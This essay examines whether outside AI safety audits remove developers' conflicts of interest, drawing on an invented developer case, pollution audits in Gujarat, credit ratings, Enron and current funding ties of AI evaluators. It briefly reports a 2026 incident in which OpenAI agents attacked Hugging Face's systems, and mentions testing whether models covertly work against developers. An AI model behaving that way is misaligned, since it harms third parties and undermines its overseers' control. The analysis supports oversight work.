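# Whether third-party AI safety audits resolve developers' conflicts of interest

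## What is the developer's conflict of interest, and what would it take to remove it?

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside organisation examines an AI developer or one of its models. The developers discussed here are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to these models and also decide whether each one is safe enough to sell. Outsiders have played a growing part in that decision since about 2023, first as testers with brief access to an unreleased model and, since the autumn of 2026, as teams based inside the company. Whether their involvement makes the decision more trustworthy depends on what was wrong with it before.

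*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers, describes the usual procedure. A company's staff first test whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, and staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The thresholds come from the company's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI writes the rule, tests whether a model has reached that level, and decides what counts as sufficient.

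OpenAI also gains if the answer is yes. Any developer that delays loses sales and gives its competitors time. Investors are watching too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had already confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock-market listing when its chief executive called for a slower pace. The evidence that might justify a delay (training records, internal test results, employees' doubts) is held inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "structural conflict of interest" and describes how safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. The conflict is structural because the pressure exists even if everyone at the company is honest.

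A developer has reasons to be careful, since after a disaster it would lose customers and probably face lawsuits. But it can lose no more than it is worth, and most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no share in the profits. Competition weakens the motive further. Brundage and colleagues observe that a careful developer pays for its precautions, while a careless one can make similar safety claims and spend less.

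Self-assessment is also weak because a company may not know how its model could do harm. An outside expert can supply that knowledge without reducing the conflict of interest. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems insiders miss, but much weaker evidence about what happens when an outsider reports a finding the developer strongly wanted to avoid.

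### Kinds of outside check

People use "audit" loosely for several activities with different purposes. In an evaluation, researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or tends to do. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. Both examine the model, so a team can run an excellent evaluation without learning whether the company follows its own rules.

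In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer is following its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, describes the benefits of these reviews and their drawbacks, including the risk of leaks and of damage to the company's reputation. The reviews are also limited by design, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

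Some reviewers examine a developer's reasoning without running new tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, did this for the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research and development. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

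A full audit is broader and covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. In an embedded assessment, the auditor's staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, so they can follow how people train a model and make decisions about it rather than only examining the finished product.

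### Six decisions in every audit

Whichever of these checks a developer commissions, someone has to decide who appoints the auditor, what the audit covers, what the auditor may see, how to interpret the results, what to publish, and what happens as a result. (The GovAI paper lists very similar questions for compliance reviews, but includes timing instead of scope.) The developer's interest can influence each of these decisions, as an invented case shows.

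Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model on 1 March, two weeks ahead of a competitor. Larkfield's safety framework includes a test of 100 hard questions about handling dangerous pathogens. A model that answers 50 or more correctly needs stronger safeguards, which would take two months to build. Larkfield's own staff run the test, and the model scores 46.

Larkfield approaches two auditors. One wants twenty working days and the right to publish. Larkfield has a launch date to meet, so it hires the other, which can finish in five days. The contract covers the model customers will use in a chat window, but not a version connected to laboratory software that Larkfield's scientists already use. The auditor may send the model questions and read its answers, but it has no access to internal records, so it never learns that an almost identical version scored 53 in January.

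The auditor's own score is 51, with a margin of error of four points. Larkfield's staff reply that the margin reaches down to 47, that two of the questions were ambiguous, and that the framework leaves the final interpretation to the company. They classify the model as below the threshold. In the system card, the report published with the model, Larkfield gives the audit one sentence, which states that outside experts' results were broadly consistent with internal ones. Larkfield omits the score of 51 because details of pathogen tests could help the wrong people. The model goes on sale on 1 March. Nothing in the contract ties the release to the result, so Larkfield could have released the model that day even with a score of 70.

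The developer made all of these choices, and it had the most to gain from them. Nobody lied, and launch dates, trade secrets and biosecurity are real considerations. An impartial person might have made one or two of the same choices. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outsiders re-run results such as a score just under a threshold, but its report also has developers choosing "the times and depths" of outside assessment.

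Parts of the Larkfield story have happened in real cases. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations.

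A reform that constrains one of a developer's decisions may lead the developer to influence the audit through another. If a law required Larkfield to open its records, Larkfield could still narrow the audit's scope. If Larkfield had to publish the whole report, it would have more reason to hire a less demanding auditor.

### Removed, relocated or shifted

Handing the judgement to an outsider can end in one of three ways.

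The conflict is removed when no one with a stake in the judgement controls it. For Larkfield, either a disinterested party would have to settle the six matters, or binding rules would have to settle them before anyone knew the score. Under a binding rule that a score of 50 means no release, Larkfield's staff could still do the arithmetic, but they could not reinterpret the result.

If the auditor acquires a stake of its own, the conflict moves to the auditor. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter meant to prevent this. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that they asked for embedded assessors who are not owned or governed by the leading developers, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. These terms would exclude the most direct stakes, but an auditor on a flat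 fee could still lose the work if the developer were free to hire another auditor the next year. An auditor that raises money from donors worried about AI may also gain from an alarming result.

An audit shifts responsibility when it moves blame without improving incentives. Brundage and colleagues list documenting reasonable care as one benefit of audits. A company can show in advance that it followed recognised, independent practices, which reduces the risk that a court later finds it negligent. This is fair if the audit was thorough, but Larkfield's five-day audit would also produce a certificate. After an accident, Larkfield could point to the auditor and the auditor could point to the terms of its contract, and neither would have had a reason to act differently beforehand.

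Each outcome should produce different evidence. If the conflict is gone, auditors report bad news about as often as the facts warrant, and developers change their release plans as a result. If the conflict has moved to the auditors, their findings vary with who chose or paid them. If only the blame has moved, developers cite their audits after a failure, even though their releases went ahead much as they would have without the audits. The conflict and the blame can easily both move.

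### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants, who have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers, distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if outside interests do not affect their judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt this. An auditor can have either kind of independence without the other. Because no one can observe an auditor's state of mind, the profession's rules mostly govern relationships, which are visible. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants recognises five threats to independence and requires safeguards wherever a threat exceeds an acceptable level.

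| Threat | Meaning | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor gains from one answer | METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep relations cordial, NPR reported. |
| Self-review | The auditor judges its own earlier work | An organisation designs a developer's bioweapons tests and later reviews whether those tests were adequate. |
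| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's cause | The consulting firm Accenture assesses Anthropic's models while another agreement has it promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. |
| Familiarity | The auditor is too close to the client | METR shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and some of its people have close friends or partners at AI companies. |
| Intimidation | The client can put pressure on the auditor | A developer lets an auditor know that a harsh report would end its early access to new models. |

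Some of these threats are hard to avoid because the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. An auditor with no ties to the developers might be independent but lack the expertise to judge whether a test is good.

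The accountants' list is also limited, because all five threats concern the auditor. A team free of all of them could still have been restricted to five days on Larkfield's chat window.

### Why developers invite auditors

When developers began to expand these arrangements in September 2026, no general law in the United States or the European Union required them to admit outside evaluators, so their reasons matter. One reason is expertise. OpenAI explained in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that no single organisation can easily hire world-class experts in every relevant subject, and that outside specialists who help grade a study give some assurance of objectivity.

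Developers also seek audits to gain credibility. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Developers may also benefit financially, as Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help them win government contracts, reassure corporate customers and obtain insurance.

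Developers also come under pressure to use outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI widened their use of them after a series of incidents. In the best known, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A developer that wants expertise benefits from hearing the truth, including bad news, as long as it hears it privately, while one that wants credibility benefits mainly from good news in public. If both motives are at work, developers are likely to restrict what auditors publish more than what they see. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* offers some support for this, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies said they were worried about trade secrets, which would lead to the same behaviour,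 so the episode does not settle which motive was stronger.

### From short tests to embedded assessors

Dario Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in written testimony in July 2023 that the company had submitted its models to independent evaluators. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's description of its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The same post describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation from which METR grew. After those tests, ARC still needed to examine the final version of the model and further train it itself before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

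By June 2026 Amodei had gone much further, calling for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 12 September he made a pledge that required no government action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

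Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded assessor on 18 September, and by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judged that the pilot's terms fell short of Altman's promise. In between, both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use outside auditors.

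Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises the four conditions Anthropic has set for such work as expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. These conditions bear on several of the six decisions, but they leave open who appoints the assessors and what the company must do if the findings are bad. Anthropic's favourite comparison is with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weakest on those same two points, and the company concedes that it is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can act against it, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among the measures he wants legislation to cover.

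## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Larkfield's auditor found a score one point above the threshold, and Larkfield explained it away. The auditor could have objected, or written a report that was harder to explain away. Whether auditors do this depends partly on what they would lose by doing so.

Suppose that reporting a bad finding raises the chance of losing the client by q, and that the client's future work is worth V. On average, honesty then costs the auditor qV. Leniency is risky too. With probability p, someone later finds out, and the auditor loses C through fines, lawsuits and the departure of other clients. An auditor who cared only about money would report the finding if

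pC > qV

If Larkfield's future work is worth $5 million and honesty raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $2 million on average. If leniency has a 5% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost $20 million, leniency costs $1 million on average, which makes it the more profitable choice.

Most auditors have too much professional pride to make this calculation. But when clients choose their auditors, strict auditors lose work to lenient ones. After a few years, the lenient ones could be doing most of the audits, even if no auditor had ever changed an opinion for money.

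Reforms can change any of the four terms. For each one, the table shows the value at which Larkfield's auditor becomes better off being honest, if the other three stay the same.

| Reform | Term it changes | Honesty pays once |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns the auditor | q falls | q is below 0.2 |
| The auditor may not sell the developer other services | V falls | V is below $2.5 million |
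| Independent checkers repeat some of the audits | p rises | p is above 10% |
| Courts or regulators impose heavier penalties | C rises | C is above $40 million |

A developer can withdraw things the auditor values, including early access to new models. The auditor's risk of losing them by being honest depends on why the developer wanted an audit. A developer looking for expert advice might keep an auditor because it is strict, in which case the auditor loses nothing by being honest.

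### Shopping among honest auditors

A developer that chooses its auditor can also benefit from honest mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe. An audit flags 70% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. If each model has one audit, 60 unsafe models and 720 safe ones receive a clean report. The chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe is then 60 in 780, or 7.7%, compared with 20% without an audit, so the report is useful.

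Suppose instead that each developer commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best. The chance that an unsafe model fails all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The other 66% of unsafe models get at least one clean report, which raises the number with a clean report from 60 to 131. Nearly all of the 800 safe models get one as well. A model with a published clean report now has a 14.1% chance of being unsafe, even though every auditor did honest work.

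The same three audits would be very informative if developers had to publish them all. Only about five unsafe models would pass all three, compared with 583 safe ones, so a model with three clean reports would have a less than 1% chance of being unsafe. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they engage would therefore help even if they still chose and paid the auditors.

The calculation assumes that the auditors make independent mistakes. If they all use the same tests, they tend to miss the same problems, so a second or third opinion helps the developer less. A developer that already knows which auditor is lenient needs only that one. If that auditor never flags anything, its clean reports leave the chance at the original 20%.

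### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the more polluting plants there have had to send the state's pollution regulator an annual audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which for most plants was less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples. So some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

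In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new arrangement for two years and left the others under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

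Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old regime, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit. They had reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit at 73% of the plants. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

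The new regime cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, where only 14% belonged. Audit firms that worked under both regimes at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better firms signing up cannot fully explain the improvement.

More accurate audits also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new regime. A few extremely high readings at old-regime plants account for part of this difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

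Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when a plant was slightly over the limit. Without a regulator prepared to act, honest audits might have had little effect on emissions.

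The researchers introduced the reforms as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though there are some hints. The pollution that auditors reported under the new regime jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, but this was a comparison over time, and something else could have changed that season. Auditors who had recently had a client checked also became more accurate at plants under the old regime, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

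The parts may also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, central payment would not stop them from picking lenient ones. Random assignment might achieve little if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee as profit or pass some of it back to the plant. Copying only the central fund would therefore go beyond the evidence. The study also covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

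The new system was more expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent to reduce pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Credit ratings

Bond ratings make it easier to isolate the effect of who pays. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Two of the largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did so in 1974. For those four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

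Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to compare S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the issuer had weaker credit, and so more to gain from a better rating. In a 2011 summary of the research, they estimated the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or over $222,000 in 2010 money.

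The effect is modest, and it does not show which set of ratings was more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. Investors also have interests of their own, since those who already own a bond do not want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the paying investor's position biased the participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result. Changing who pays may therefore replace one bias with another.

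In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks were selling securities made from bundles of loans, and issuers were still paying for ratings. Scholl's opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* argues that a bank that could not get the top grade from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl gives no source for this, but there is independent evidence of commercial pressure on ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Griffin and Tang, who compared the judgements of two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored the securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

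The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that having issuers pay for their credit ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of 2008, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. But this only shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. Investors also needed to know how likely a top-rated security was to default, and an agency can rank every security correctly while understating the risk of all of them. Similarly, an AI auditor could correctly identify the riskier of two models and wrongly pass both.

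### Enron and the value of a reputation

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. The most famous failure of this arrangement involved Enron, an American energy company that used partnerships to keep debts off its books and collapsed in late 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

Andersen also consulted for Enron, and the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that this work brought in $27 million on top of its other fees. Congressional investigators later obtained notes from a February 2001 meeting at Andersen. According to Fox News (2015), the notes show that staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was making money from one of the partnerships. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and judged that the firm could manage the risks, and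 Andersen kept Enron as a client.

Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times, "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client," but said an auditor who agrees to everything could go to jail. He also said there was not yet enough information to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen. The firm admitted only to "honest errors", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001).

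Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had a reasonable defence. CFO quotes him as saying that Andersen was a $10 billion organisation and that Enron accounted for a fraction of 1% of its fees, so it would have been foolish to risk the whole firm for one client. In the model, honesty is more profitable than leniency whenever p is greater than qV/C. If Enron was worth 1% of the firm, and honesty added 0.4 to the chance of losing it, leniency made financial sense only if the chance of a ruinous discovery was below 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

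The discovery did ruin Andersen. The firm surrendered its American licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to Andersen's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

Perhaps Andersen badly underestimated the chance of discovery, or perhaps the people making the decisions had different incentives from the firm as a whole. For a partner who works mainly for one large client, V may be most of their income, while colleagues across the firm share the losses from a scandal. It is also possible that nobody weighed the gains against the risks at all. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, "honest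 errors" could be a sincere description of a biased audit.

One scandal does not show how common the problem was. Two 2002 studies looked for it in data on many companies and reached different conclusions. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for consulting and other extra services showed more signs of manipulated profits. These companies made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgement, and their earnings were more often very close to expectations. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer of these signs.

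DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the fees auditors earned from other services and their going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. They thought the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed anything auditors could gain by pleasing the client. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, later tested the same kind of warning with a different method and found that, in the years around 2002, higher fees for other services were associated with fewer warnings and more corrections to published accounts.

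The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. Leniency about whether a company will survive is fairly easy to discover, because everyone can see when a company goes bankrupt soon after its auditor raised no concerns. An auditor who accepts a generous estimate of next year's unpaid bills is much less likely to be caught. In all of the studies, clients paid their own auditors, so the researchers could test whether extra fees made audits worse but could not compare these auditors with independently appointed ones.

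### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reduced V by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. The act also raised p and C by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can penalise them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, had argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

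The inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments do not allow the PCAOB to inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared those auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. He found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began.

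*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later gave more clients adverse opinions, including clients whose accounts contained errors. Fees also rose, probably because the firms were doing more work.

Clients put much less pressure on auditors. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research that found little evidence of American companies changing auditors after a critical inspection report. This weakens the argument from reputation, because a bad reputation does an auditor little harm if clients stay. Defenders of the rating agencies made a similar argument, that no fee could be worth losing investors' trust. But *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* of ratings notes that several studies have found that who pays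 affects the level of the rating.

Inspectors can come under pressure too. In its 2022 and 2023 inspections, the PCAOB concluded that the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26% of the audits it examined. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, asks in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) whether the firms improved that quickly or the inspectors became more lenient.

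By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The new chair had worked at Ernst & Young, whose deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. Kramer admits that his suspicion is speculative because the inspection process is confidential. The public can't easily tell whether the firms have improved or the inspectors have become lenient. If the inspectors have become lenient, p has fallen for every auditor they oversee.

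### What carries over to AI

The basic incentive is the same in AI. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, to work out who should audit advanced AI. It describes auditors chosen by the company as "lenient for re-selection" and says those appointed by a public body must do good work to be chosen again. These are idealised types based on earlier research, and the paper does not measure how well each regime works. It is still reasonable to expect AI auditors to respond to incentives much as other auditors do.

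An AI auditor would probably depend more on each client than Andersen did on Enron, which provided about 1% of its revenue. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an auditor of those models would have few clients. If it had four that paid equally, losing one would cut its income by a quarter. The other three might also hear how strict it had been. Strictness could then improve the auditor's reputation with the public but damage it among developers.

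Auditors are also scarce. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, enough to make random assignment meaningful. If only three organisations can run a difficult biological test, a developer will soon be assigned the same one again. Regulators may also be reluctant to ban one of the three for poor work. Scholl claims that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

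A shortage of auditors has some advantages, though. It gives developers fewer chances to shop for a favorable opinion. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in the United States this incentive has not been enough without regulation. They propose assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client, which would suit an auditor who has to learn how a developer trains its models.

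A more serious difference is that AI has no settled standard of safety. The legal limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar results. Checkers could repeat some AI tests, such as Larkfield's 100 questions about pathogens, in much the same way, but not a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If two auditors disagree about that, it is hard to tell whether one was lenient or both were honest, so p stays low.

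Accuracy pay would have the same problem. An auditor who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor might try to guess the other's answer instead of looking for the right one. This also matters for random assignment, which Scholl objects would remove the competition meant to encourage auditors to develop better tests. In Gujarat, accuracy pay gave auditors another reason to do good work, but it relied on a measurement everyone could accept.

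Errors in AI audits may also stay hidden for a long time. Companies go bankrupt every year, so the public can regularly compare financial audits with what happened. But an unsafe AI model might be used for years without causing a disaster, and during that time a careless audit would look the same as a careful one. Delay also weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose Larkfield's auditor would lose the $20 million only after ten years, and it discounts future money at 10% a year. The loss is then worth about $7.7 million today. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of leniency falls from $1 million to less than $0.4 million.

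Heavier penalties can only partly make up for this, because raising a potential fine from $20 million to $40 million makes no difference to a small nonprofit that cannot pay $20 million. It may be easier to reduce q by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. But an auditor whom nobody can dismiss or check has little reason to work hard. In Gujarat, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy addressed this problem, but nobody has yet shown what could replace them for the parts of an AI audit that depend on judgement.

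## What ties bind today's AI auditors to the companies they examine?

METR accepts no payment from the developers it assesses. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks developers to pay the market rate. OpenAI chose both for the assessments it announced in November 2026. Auditors who refuse fees may still depend on a developer through a shared business, free use of its models, friends on its staff or the hope of being invited back.

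### Fees

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation as money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results. The contract excerpts it published with this policy refer to the assessor as "Supplier".

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations. Apollo wants evaluation to develop as older industries have, and it thinks evaluators should earn a fair price at least until a better mechanism exists. It refuses any pay that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, only payment under the evaluation contracts. Unlike a fee for a defined piece of work, a grant is a favour that the developer can choose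 not to repeat.

Besides setting fair fees, the reform in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. OpenAI still chooses its auditors, so it could replace Apollo next year.

Some auditors charge no fees. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including its reviews of developers' reports and its tests of new models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, similarly refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives. Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

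OpenAI's four assessors therefore have quite different relationships with the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Payment | Another tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Refuses fees but accepts free usage | A second, broader assessment whose scope the two have yet to agree |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Generally asks for a market-rate fee | Joint research with OpenAI in 2025 |
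| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI's general policy is to offer compensation | A second assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's general policy is to offer compensation | Reported takeover interest from OpenAI |

OpenAI's policy predates these agreements by a year, and it does not establish whether Transluce and Goodfire accepted money or how much Apollo receives. Readers of the four assessments would want to know both. A $5 million fee could put much more pressure on a small organisation than a $200,000 fee, even if neither depended on the findings.

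### METR's money

An auditor that takes no fees has to find money elsewhere. METR relies mainly on donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

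METR does not accept donations from employees of the leading developers, or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than refusing money only from the companies and their executives, and the difference matters because a research engineer with valuable shares may have as much to lose from a bad report as a manager. But a ban on employee donations does not cover former employees who kept their shares or outside investors in the same company.

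Large donations make METR less vulnerable to pressure from any one developer, since no developer can cut them off directly. Donors worried about AI risk might still reward alarming results, although METR's stated mission is to publish evidence about risks and about how well safeguards work, which can include reassuring results. There is no direct evidence that donors have influenced its findings in either direction.

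METR accepts what it calls "significant" free usage of developers' models. The amount is known for one case, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly because they needed AI systems to help read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

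The $400,000 in credits is less than 0.6% of the $71 million. METR could have paid for them itself, which would have removed one of the conflicts it discloses. But they covered only one investigation, and METR also uses free credits in its other research and engineering. OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high limits on how fast they could use its models, which an ordinary customer might not have been able to buy.

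### Why access can do the work of a fee

METR's work with unreleased models probably gives it a stronger incentive to stay on good terms with developers than its free usage of their models does. Other donors could cover the cost of that usage, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model.

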